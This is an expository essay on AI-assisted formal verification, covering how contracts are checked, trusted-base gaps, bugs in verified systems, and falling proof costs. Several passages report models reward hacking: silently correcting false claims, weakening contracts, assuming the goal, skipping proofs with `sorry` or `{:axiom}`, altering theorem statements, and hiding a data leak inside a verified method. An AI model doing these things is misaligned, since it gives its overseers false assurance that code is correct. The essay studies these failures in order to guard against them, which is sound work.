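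Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, look at what happens when the original English is wrong. A faithful translation of a false claim should also be false, so that an attempt to prove it fails and reveals the mistake. One of their examples says that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right number is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 3ˣ. Kimina, a model trained to write Lean, produced this theorem:

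```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number, so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, never 5. The assumption `h` is therefore impossible. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean accepts a proof of the false claim. When the claim had the right number, 45, Kimina made x a real number, and the assumption could be true.

The benchmark repeats this experiment on a large scale:

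1. The researchers take 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people have checked.
2. A model changes each step slightly to make it false.
3. The system under test translates both versions into Lean.
4. A separate model tries to prove each Lean statement and its negation.

If the translation of the false version can be proved, the translator has silently corrected the mistake. The method doesn't count a translation as bad when the proof search fails, so it gives a lower bound on the number of bad translations. Step 2 didn't always produce a false version, but three models classified 97.8% of the versions as false.

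All four models trained specifically to write Lean had high rates of silent correction, which means turning a false claim into a true theorem. Goedel, the best of them at translating true claims, was generally the most likely to do this. The researchers suspect training is responsible, since it rewards statements that have proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made silent corrections much less often.

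The study covers mathematics, but the same thing could happen to a software requirement. Suppose the bank's written rules contain a mistake. If the translator quietly fixes it, the developers get a sensible contract, but the bank's staff keep working from the faulty rules. Preserving the mistake in the translation would give somebody a chance to notice it.

### The easiest way to pass

As in the vericoding experiments, an agent can get a file accepted by weakening the contract or by assuming what it was supposed to prove. If training rewards acceptance alone, these shortcuts earn the same reward as a real proof, and the model will probably find them more often because they need only one line. Training then makes them more common, even if the model has no intention to deceive. In *The proof is in the spec*, an essay from the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026)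 also argue that an agent rewarded for completing the proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

A verify-repair loop can also change a statement without any such training. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check each step. Experts judged the translations of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithful. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose so that the matrix sizes didn't match. Lean wouldn't compile a faithful translation, so the loop kept revising until it had corrected the student's work, even though the prompt told the model to preserve mistakes.

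Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave an agent access to Lean's error messages. The messages accounted for most of the agent's gain in statements that compiled, but nearly half of that gain was statements that failed the check on meaning.

A model that writes its own contract can make the proof easier without obviously cheating. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that excluding valid inputs makes verification artificially easy, while a more complete contract can require a harder proof. A score based only on whether programs verify therefore favours incomplete contracts. The paper's benchmark gives credit only if the program verifies and the contract covers every requirement on a list that people prepared in advance.

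Developers usually lock the contract and its definitions and ban `assume`, as in the verify-repair systems above. The ban must also cover Dafny attributes such as `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`, which skip a proof, and Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing one. After the run, a tool or a person should check that the agent proved the statement the developer requested.

Cornish and colleagues needed this last check even though their proving model had a fixed statement to prove. The model sometimes altered the statement and proved the altered version, and the researchers didn't count those results as proofs. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for VeriFast, another program verifier. It records whether the model left each function's contract equivalent, strengthened it or weakened it, and whether the model changed what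 the code does.

These defences protect a good contract from the agent, but if the agent wrote the contract, locking it only preserves the agent's mistakes.

### Running the contract on right and wrong answers

Post2Exe, the check that Vempaty and colleagues borrowed from VeriContest, treats the postcondition as a program to test. It translates the postcondition into executable code, then runs it on outputs that somebody has already marked as right or wrong. Here are three postconditions for the account, with an opening balance of 100 and the withdrawals 70, 50 and 20:

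| Output | `r >= 0` | `r == Run(...)` | The same, but `Run` stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (right) | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 0 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 30 | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 100 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| −40 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The weak postcondition accepts three of the four wrong outputs. It also accepts the right one, so a check that used only right outputs would have missed the weakness. The postcondition for the wrong request also fails, but only because somebody knew that the answer should be 10.

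This check covers only the examples provided. To measure how much this matters, Wang and colleagues collected 13,716 Verus files from several systems and models, each with a generated contract, and examined the files that Verus accepted. Running the contracts in those files on examples rejected 23.6% of them. Verus could prove only 63.2% of the remaining contracts equivalent to a reference contract.

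To compare a generated contract with a reference, researchers had Verus try to prove four implications. Let P and Q be the generated contract's precondition and postcondition, and P₀ and Q₀ the reference's.

| To prove | What the generated contract may do if it isn't true |
|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | Exclude valid inputs |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | Accept wrong outputs |
| P ⇒ P₀ | Admit invalid inputs |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | Reject right outputs |

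If all four implications hold, the contracts are equivalent. Further checks looked for preconditions that nothing satisfies and postconditions that everything satisfies. Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed every check without a warning. The other 57.7% were not necessarily wrong, because Verus can fail to prove a true implication and the reference contract may itself contain a mistake.

### Proving the tests from the contract

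Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, have Dafny prove test assertions instead of running them. For the account, such a test looks like this:

```dafny
method TestContract() {
  var r := ApplyWithdrawals(100, [70, 50, 20]);
  assert r == 10;
}
```

Dafny has to prove the assertion from the contract alone, as it does for any caller, so `ensures r >= 0` isn't enough. The proof succeeds with `ensures r == Run(balance, amounts)`, though the developer may have to add an assertion about an intermediate step. A missing or weak postcondition therefore shows up as an ordinary verification error, which an agent can read and act on.

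In one of the study's examples, a method searches an array for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that covered −1 and results of zero or more but did not rule out −2 and below. The code verified, but every test failed. Another attempt passed all the ordinary tests, even though it required the first position of the value and the request allowed any position.

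To detect that mistake, the researchers added assertions that Dafny should fail to prove. In the array 3, 2, 1, 3, the value 3 is at positions 0 and 3, so a correct contract doesn't imply that the result is 0. If Dafny proves that it is 0, the contract is too strict. For the account, `assert r == 30` would be a useful test, because Dafny will prove it if an impossible assumption has made everything provable.

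Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that verified for 98.2% of 110 small Dafny programs. In a manual comparison, the generated contracts were equivalent to the experts' in 106 of the 110 cases. The other four had an overly strict postcondition or a weak precondition, and all four were correct after another round that included the assertions meant to fail. These results are better than those in the Codeforces study, probably because the programs were simpler and came with working code and good tests. The method still checks only the cases that somebody thought of, and the researchers recommend manual inspection for cheating.

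### Comparing the contract with the code

*Clover* (Sun et al., 2024) looks for disagreements among a program's code, comments and contract. In one check, a model reconstructs the code from the contract for comparison with the original. If the contract is only `r >= 0`, the reconstructed program might return 0, which would show that the contract is incomplete.

Agreement among the code, the comments and the contract is weaker evidence, because a model given a poor contract could still write the right code by inferring the program's purpose from the name `ApplyWithdrawals`. A misreading that all three share would also go unnoticed.

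Another approach, also used with property tests, is to create mutants, which are versions of the program with deliberate faults, and check whether the contract rejects their results. The postcondition is too weak if it accepts the outputs of both a mutant that returns 0 and one that refuses every withdrawal.

Mutation testing with a verifier can easily make a weak contract look strong. Suppose the postcondition is `r >= 0` but the loop still has the invariant `r == Run(balance, amounts[..i])`. Almost any change to the code breaks the invariant, so Dafny rejects the mutant even if the postcondition would allow it. A fair test has to check the mutant's outputs directly against the postcondition, or let the agent look for new invariants. A good contract should also accept mutants that don't change the correct program's results, such as one that only adds a comparison with the opening balance.

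Mutation testing can show that a contract is too weak to exclude a particular fault, but not that the original program did what the bank wanted.

### Taking the specification from an existing program

Sometimes a program that people trust already exists, and the task is to rewrite it in another language or make it faster. The old program can then serve as the specification. For every permitted input x, the new program must satisfy

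new(x) = old(x)

When a new program replaces an old one, the old one can serve as the specification. Nobody has to write down separately what happens when a withdrawal is too large, for example, because the old program already determines it. The company Theorem used this approach in lf-lean, a translation of a Rocq textbook into Lean, with the original as the standard of correctness.

The new program also inherits the old one's bugs. If the bank's existing code charges retried requests twice, a faithful replacement must too. The approach doesn't help with new features, which have no old behaviour to copy.

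A proof that a new program matches an old one also needs a formal description of the old one. Tolmach and Klaus warn that a model asked to translate TypeScript into Lean may drop an error path or wrongly assume that a function never calls back into the code that called it. The proof would then compare the new program with an incorrect copy of the old one. They prefer a translator with fixed rules, because fixing a faulty rule corrects every translation that uses it. An easier check is to run the original and the formal version on the same generated inputs and compare the results. This finds some mistakes but can't prove that the two are equivalent.

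### Reading the contract

Somebody who knows what the bank wants can read the contract. This is the only remedy here that can catch a misreading shared by the code, the tests and the specification, but it is fallible. Wang and colleagues used automatic checks to select 61 suspicious contracts from 762 reference contracts, and found likely defects in 36 of those. After they repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to it, so the benchmark had wrongly rejected ten correct contracts.

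The reviewer also has to know which questions to ask. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several processes share. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, which operations are atomic, and what happens if the computer runs out of memory. A reviewer who hasn't thought about memory is unlikely to notice that the contract doesn't mention it.

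Concrete examples can make a specification easier to read. A bank employee who can't follow a recursive function can still say whether a balance of 100 and withdrawals of 70, 50 and 20 should leave 10. An agent could look for inputs on which two plausible contracts disagree and ask about those. In this example, a contract that skips the overdrawing withdrawal of 50 would leave 10, while one that stops there would leave 30.

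None of these remedies can show that a contract captures everything the bank wants. They compare the contract with examples, code, comments, another contract or a reader's understanding, any of which may be wrong or not cover the behaviour in question. For example, one contract might let a retry succeed after a deposit while another forbids it. Both can have strong postconditions and valid proofs, so somebody at the bank still has to decide which behaviour is right.

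## What a valid proof leaves uncovered

Suppose the bank has settled every question about withdrawals, the contract matches its decisions, and Dafny has proved that the account program meets the contract. The bank could still charge a customer twice. The compiler might mistranslate the loop, the database might lose the record of a charge, or the customer might enter the same withdrawal again under a new identifier. The proof rules out none of these, because it relies on other software and covers only what the contract mentions.

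### What has to be right

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it says. For a program that somebody actually runs, it includes these parts:

| Part | Dafny | Lean or Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Dafny's translation to Boogie, Boogie itself and the solver Z3 | The logic, and the kernel (the small core program that checks every step) |
| Compilation | Dafny's translation to C#, Java or another language, then that language's compiler | Lean's compiler and a C compiler, or Rocq's translation to OCaml and OCaml's compiler |
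| Runtime | Dafny's library and the target language's | Lean's or OCaml's |
| Declared assumptions | Contracts for code in other languages | Axioms, and compiled code that stands in for a definition |
| Machine | Operating system and hardware | Operating system and hardware |

Dafny and Lean differ most in how they check proofs. If Z3 wrongly reports that a formula can't be false, Dafny accepts the program. In Lean, a tactic such as `omega` has to produce a proof that the kernel then checks, so a bug in `omega` can make a proof fail but can't make a false theorem pass. Anyone who runs a compiled Lean program and expects a theorem to describe it also has to trust the compiler, though *Trust*, an online guide to what Lean users rely on, says the compiler doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Dafny programs go through two translations on the way to an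 executable, and *Baking for Dafny* (2025) notes that users have to trust both.

Declared assumptions are the easiest part to get wrong. The account's record of charged identifiers would probably sit in a database, and Dafny can't check the database's code. The developer writes a contract for it, marked `{:extern}`, which Dafny assumes is true. *Modeling External State Correctly*, a page from the Dafny project's wiki, gives the example of a string-to-string map written in C#. One version of its contract uses a ghost variable, `content`, to track the map's contents, but any Dafny code can assign to that variable. A caller can therefore add a key to `content` without adding it to the real map, and Dafny will prove that the map contains the key. An earlier version was worse because it let Dafny prove `false`.

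### Bugs in the checkers

Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan point out in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) that nobody has proved Dafny's verifier or compiler correct, and that researchers have found soundness bugs in both. A soundness bug in a verifier lets it accept a false claim. A compiler bug can be just as harmful, because the compiled program can behave differently from the source code even when the proof about that code is valid. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) calls these compiler bugs particularly insidious because neither code review nor verification of the source will find them.

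Nezamabadi and colleagues built a replacement for part of the toolchain, consisting of two programs that they proved correct in the proof assistant HOL4. One computes Dafny's verification conditions, and the other compiles Dafny to CakeML, whose compiler already has a correctness proof down to machine code. They compiled and ran 18 examples, including binary search. So far, the toolchain covers only a subset of Dafny, which includes arrays but not the `seq<int>` lists in the account program.

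Lean's kernel is much smaller than Dafny's verifier, but it has had soundness bugs too. In July 2026, Lean fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). A malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug to make the kernel accept any theorem. This added little danger, because such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. Users who expect cheating are supposed to run a separate tool called comparator, which the bug didn't affect. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer), exports it, and checks it outside the sandbox. It also checks that the theorem proved is the one the user asked for.

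Six days later, Lean fixed a second bug, which did get past comparator. Ramana Kumar had found that the kernel skipped part of its type checking for certain nested data types, so an attacker could prove anything. Comparator can also run a second checker, nanoda, which an independent developer wrote in Rust. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had another, whose fix had only just come out. Kumar demonstrated a proof that exploited both bugs.

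If two checkers have unrelated bugs, an honest mistake is very unlikely to slip past both. An author who is trying to cheat can look for a proof that exploits one bug in each, as Kumar did, so a second checker protects less against cheating than against honest mistakes. Lean's language reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model can belong in that category without intending harm, because training may have rewarded it for such shortcuts.

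Another approach is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete checker for Lean, written in Lean, with correctness proofs for parts of the kernel. The checker runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can check all of Lean's mathematical library.

A proof that relies on the compiler can also go wrong without a kernel bug. Lean lets authors settle a calculation by running compiled code and assuming the answer is right, which is faster than doing the calculation in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a function that extracts part of a string. When the starting position was extremely large, Lean's logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and the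 security firm used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor displayed the usual blue ticks, but Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms showed an extra axiom for the compiled calculation.

None of these reports describes a false theorem that anyone had relied on. The Lean bugs matter mainly for proofs from authors who might cheat, while a compiler bug can affect anyone who runs the program.

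### Bugs around the proved code

The best evidence on how verified software fails comes from attempts to break it. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code.

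One of these compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. At the time, the proof didn't cover all of the front end, which reads the C source and prepares it for translation. The researchers found six bugs there that produced wrong code. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program returned 0, which means false.

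Two more bugs involved the proved part. CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on one field in an instruction. The compiler tried to store −44,432 in that field, although a signed 16-bit number can't go below −32,768. The proof was valid for the modeled processor, but not for the real one. In this case the assembler, the next tool in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

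Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the optimisations happen, although they had found them there in every other compiler they tested. They spent about six years of processor time looking. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, they could find no wrong-code bugs in the development version either.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result for three research prototypes: IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which use Rocq. The researchers read the source code, tested the systems with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs.

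| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer (the unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk) | 11 | Verdi's server assumed that a single read from the network always returns a whole request |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool accepted every program if Z3 crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's didn't require the server to carry out each request only once |
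| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Most of the shim bugs came from assumptions about the operating system or the network. Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. When a message arrived twice, the server applied the update twice, so the old value could overwrite a newer one. Verdi saved its state by erasing the old copy on disk before writing the new one, so a crash in between lost the data.

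One bug counted in the shim layer was in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function called itself once for each missing log entry, so when a server had fallen behind by more than 500,000 requests, the program ran out of stack memory and crashed. The function computed the right list, but the proof didn't cover how much memory that took.

The gap in IronFleet's specification involves repeated requests, the same problem as the bank's retries. The server had code to recognise them, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, Dafny still accepted the program. The developers already knew about the gap and didn't consider it a bug because they didn't think their definition of correctness covered it. A bank that read only the words "verified server" would probably have assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

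The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for errors in the distributed protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement, but found none. Over one year, users and developers of four well-known unverified systems reported 12 such errors. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the bug counts directly, because the unverified systems are larger and have far more users. Still, both studies suggest that proofs work very well for the code they cover. Developers can focus their tests on the specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines. A test kit aimed at these parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

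In a more recent case, ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the code with the theorems and documentation removed. In about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the code on more than 105 million generated inputs. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

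The first was in the archive parser, which no theorem covered. It believed whatever file size the archive claimed, so a 156-byte file could make it request several exabytes of memory and crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic that starts again from 0 at 2⁶⁴. If a file claimed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime calculated

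24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

Lean reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read an enormous file into them, overwriting other memory. The bug affected any Lean program that let an outsider choose the size of a read. A fix came out in April (Lean, 2026).

### Requirements that are hard to state

Extending the proofs would have prevented many of these bugs. For other requirements, the difficulty is writing a statement to prove.

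A valid proof can leave running time uncovered. A developer can add a ghost counter to the account program, increase it on every pass of every loop, and have Dafny prove that it never exceeds the number of withdrawals. This rules out a program that starts again from the first withdrawal at each step. But the time each step takes depends on the processor, the compiler and whatever else the server is doing, so proving that every request gets an answer within a second would require a model of all three.

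Secrecy is difficult for another reason. Whether a program keeps a secret depends on a comparison of two runs. Let s be the secret, x the public input and out(s, x) what an outsider sees. The strictest form of secrecy requires

∀s₁, s₂, x: out(s₁, x) = out(s₂, x)

If a program keeps a secret, changing the secret must not change anything an outsider sees. This requirement compares two runs, but an ordinary postcondition or TLA+ property describes only one. A developer can get around this by writing a program that runs two copies of the code with different secrets, and then proving that their outputs match.

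But the account program violates the strict rule even when it does exactly what the bank wants. Suppose a shop asks to withdraw 50. The program approves the request if the customer has 100 and refuses it if the customer has 30, so the shop learns whether the balance is at least 50. The bank must therefore specify what the shop may learn. A reasonable rule is that the shop must not be able to tell apart two accounts that get the same approvals. Even that rule covers only the outputs in the model. If refusals take longer for some balances than for others, the shop can learn more by timing them.

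User interfaces are harder still. The bank could prove that the amount on the screen equals the amount in the request, but not that customers will understand the screen. If a customer misreads "request pending" as a failure and enters the withdrawal again, the phone creates a new identifier and the account program correctly charges both requests. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification serves its purpose usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world, which a better programming language can't easily address.

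Learned components have the same problem. If the bank uses a neural network to detect fraud, it can prove that the program refuses every withdrawal the network flags, but not that the network flags every fraud. Proving that would require a formula for fraud, and the bank uses a network because nobody has one.

Some researchers nevertheless want to extend formal guarantees from code to AI systems that act in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that provides evidence that the AI system meets the specification in that model. Supporters expect this to give stronger assurance than tests, which cover only the situations somebody tried. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can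 model or measure the physical world precisely enough for strong guarantees against the most serious threats. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar point, that the world is partly unknown, and adds that even a small AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Size matters less if the verifier checks only the actions that the AI system proposes, but the verifier still needs a model of their consequences, and that model becomes part of the trusted base. Dickson's objection therefore seems stronger, at least for systems that deal with people or biology, while a well-understood machine might be easier to model.

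### Naming the property

*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it. For lean-zip, one of these would be that decompression reverses compression for data under a gigabyte. A reader can see that this doesn't cover the archive parser. A narrow property can still be useful. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* gives the example of Rust's borrow checker, which guarantees that a program in the safe part of the language won't cause memory errors, whatever else it does.

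According to Keles, the shorter label used to work because verification was slow and rare. When researchers called CompCert a verified compiler, others could assume that the theorem was worth proving, because the researchers' reputations depended on it, reviewers had examined the work, and other people had built on it. Even so, CompCert had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software perhaps a thousandfold, too much for anyone to examine in the same way.

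He also argues that a person can check a bug report more easily than a claim of verification. A bug report claims that the program goes wrong on a particular input, which the reader can run. A claim of verification covers every permitted input. The reader can leave the proof to the checker, but has to examine the definitions, the prover and the model of the language, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the claim.

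This is right about the amount of work, though bug reports need some judgement too. Running the input shows what the program does, but somebody still has to decide whether that is wrong. Many of the agent-written reports described earlier were invalid. A bug report also can't show that no other bugs remain. CompCert and lean-zip are convincing partly because each had a proof and a long, determined search for bugs.

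One reply to Keles is to shrink the trusted base. Engineers can prove facts about the compiled binary instead of the source code, as Anthropic and the company Theorem have recently done. They then don't have to trust the compiler or model the programming language, and one model of the processor works for programs in many languages. A proof that covers the whole binary also covers the runtime, so it could have caught the faulty size calculation in Lean.

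Keles welcomes this approach but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. Engineers still have to trust their models of the processor and of how Linux runs a process. The earlier bugs support his view. CompCert's model of the PowerPC was incomplete, and Verdi's developers misunderstood how the operating system delivers network data. A proof about the binary could contain either mistake. It also covers only the properties that engineers choose to specify.

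A proof removes the need to trust the code's author about the properties it covers, which is the idea behind Necula's proof-carrying code. It gives no reason to trust an untrusted author about anything else. For example, Dafny by default lets a method print text without mentioning it in the contract. An agent could therefore add a line to `ApplyWithdrawals` that writes every customer's balance to the server's log, and Dafny would still prove that the final balance is right.

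A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it. Lean's reference warns that a malicious program can take over the user's computer, after which no further check can be trusted. Anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted author should therefore build it in a sandbox, write the theorem statement separately, and use the comparator tool to confirm that the proof's theorem matches it.

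## Cost and scale

Until recently, few organisations could afford a formal proof, so few had to worry about what one leaves uncovered. The usual example of how much work a proof took is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), by Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, describes a proof that about 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines in Isabelle and took about 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day for each line of C.

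About nine person-years of that work went into tools and libraries that would not need to be built again, and the team expected a similar kernel to need about six person-years of proof. Even that is nearly three times the 2.2 person-years it took to design and write seL4. The abstract specification took about four person-months.

### Kleppmann's prediction

Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, used the seL4 figures in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (December 2025). He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so companies have had good reason to do without proofs. Language models could change this by writing the proofs. When a model writes an invalid proof, the proof checker rejects it and the model can try again. Kleppmann also expects demand for verification to grow, because people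 can't review all the code that models write. The hard part would then be writing the specification, which still takes expertise but far less time than writing a proof by hand.

seL4's specification took four person-months and its proof took 240. If models had cut the work of the proof by a factor of 100, it would have taken 2.4 person-months, less than the specification. Eliminating the rest of the proof work would then have saved only 2.4 of the remaining 6.4 person-months.

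### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzz tests. Each test has an entry point, a small function that receives a string of bytes and passes it to the library.

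The method had four steps:

1. Claude turned an existing fuzz test into a formal specification.
2. It wrote a proof about the library's compiled instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design.
3. Rocq checked the proof.
4. If there was a bug, Claude repaired the code and wrote a new proof for the repaired version.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains what the proofs establish. For an entry point f, the claim is roughly

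∀x: size(x) < 64 MB ⇒ f(x) exits normally

A program exits normally if it doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion. A fuzzer checks this on as many inputs as time allows. A 64-megabyte file contains about 512 million bits, so the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits.

The work exposed hundreds of hidden bugs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. In one, a counter could drop below its minimum during decompression and cause an out-of-bounds write. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers get through small inputs much faster, so they are unlikely to try one that large. The work also exposed a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

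The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point, nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof. Proofs about machine code are long because a single line of C can become several instructions, each with its own effect on registers and memory, so the total length is a poor measure of how hard the theorems were.

The guarantees cover only single-threaded, statically linked programs (those that carry their libraries inside the executable) in a modelled Linux environment. They would not cover the race between the bank's two workers. They also would not cover the Arm or x86 version of the same library, which most phones and servers run, because each instruction set needs its own proof.

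The property is also weak, since an account program that always returns 0 never crashes. If the bank's fuzz test also asserted that the result matched that of `Run`, the proof would have to cover that too, but somebody would first have to write `Run`. Anthropic and Theorem could work on 123 libraries at once partly because "doesn't crash" means much the same thing in each.

### Four weeks on Signal

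In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a proof of properties that are much harder to state. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents in a system called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The code comes from libsignal, the library the app uses, compiled for 64-bit Arm processors.

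One verified part sets up the first shared secret between two people. Another, the Triple Ratchet, keeps changing the keys during a conversation, so someone who steals one key can read only a limited number of messages. The specification therefore has to define what an attacker can see and do, which secrets the attacker may already have stolen, and which messages must still stay private.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, registers and memory, and of how Linux runs a process. People and agents then drafted the specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. After that, the agents wrote the proofs, audited them and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again.

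Kohli and Chaudhuri put the proof at over three million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines for the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million for linking the binary to the processor model. The two counts probably include different things. By the larger count, more than 80% of the lines concern the machine code rather than the cryptography.

The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the system proved the faulty version insecure in both cases. A proof of insecurity is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove security, because a prover can also fail on correct code. However, the test covered only two bugs, and the researchers already knew about both.

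The whole project took four weeks. That is hard to compare with seL4's 20 person-years, because it is calendar time and doesn't account for how many people and agents were working. DeepMind also had a head start, because Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean were already working on verifying the protocol and its Rust code, a project that Lean FRO (2026) calls Signal Shot. UA.News' *Google DeepMind verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises a report by Ars Technica, says that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation sped up the analysis and that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost.

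The researchers agree with Kleppmann's second point. Their paper, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, concludes that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Most of their effort went into specifications, whereas in the seL4 project the specification had been a tiny fraction of the work.

The two projects support the prediction with one qualification. Specifications are the bottleneck for properties specific to a program, such as Signal's secrecy or the bank's rule about retries, but those for generic properties, such as the absence of crashes, take very little work to write. Neither project shows that verification has become mainstream, because AI companies ran both with specialists and as much computing as they chose to use.

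### Code designed for its proof

Libsignal and the OSS-Fuzz libraries were written before anyone planned to formally verify them, so the proofs had to fit the existing code. A team writing new code can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

The most useful choice is to separate pure code from code with effects. A pure function always returns the same result for the same input and changes nothing else. Reading a database, sending a message and checking the time are effects. For the account, the pure part could be one function:

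step(balance, record, request) = (new balance, new record, reply)

A small shell around `step` reads the balance and the record from the database, calls it, saves the results and sends the reply. The proof doesn't have to cover networks, disks or other parts of the program changing the balance while `step` runs.

Researchers tried this approach on a RISC-V interpreter, a program that carries out RISC-V machine instructions one at a time. An agent planned how to divide the interpreter into pure and effectful parts. For the pure parts, it wrote specifications, code and proofs in Rocq, then extracted ordinary code from them. The interpreter covers all 47 instructions of the basic 32-bit set, and nobody intervened after supplying the requirements.

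An interpreter suits this method unusually well because each instruction is almost a pure function, taking the current registers and memory and producing new ones. RISC-V's designers have also published a manual that defines exactly what each instruction should do, whereas the bank has no such manual. The agent also wrote its own specifications, so it could have put the same misreading of the requirements into both the specification and the code.

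In the account program, the shell would remain unproved, yet it must save the balance and the record together and prevent two workers from calling `step` with the same old record. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in this kind of connecting code. Separating the parts reduces the work of proof and shows the team where to concentrate its tests.

### What a proof costs now

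*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives the clearest cost estimate, at a few dollars per line of Rust. The researchers gave the proof work to coding agents, which produced about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof. Claude Opus 4.6 completed most of the work. Costs varied widely with the algorithm and the model.

If a person-year costs $150,000, seL4's 20 person-years come to $3 million, or about $345 for each line of C. At $3 a line, a Rust program of the same length would cost about $26,000. This suggests that the cost has fallen around a hundredfold, but the comparison overstates the models' advantage because cryptographic algorithms usually have short, precise published definitions, which kernels don't, and the seL4 total also includes years of work on tools.

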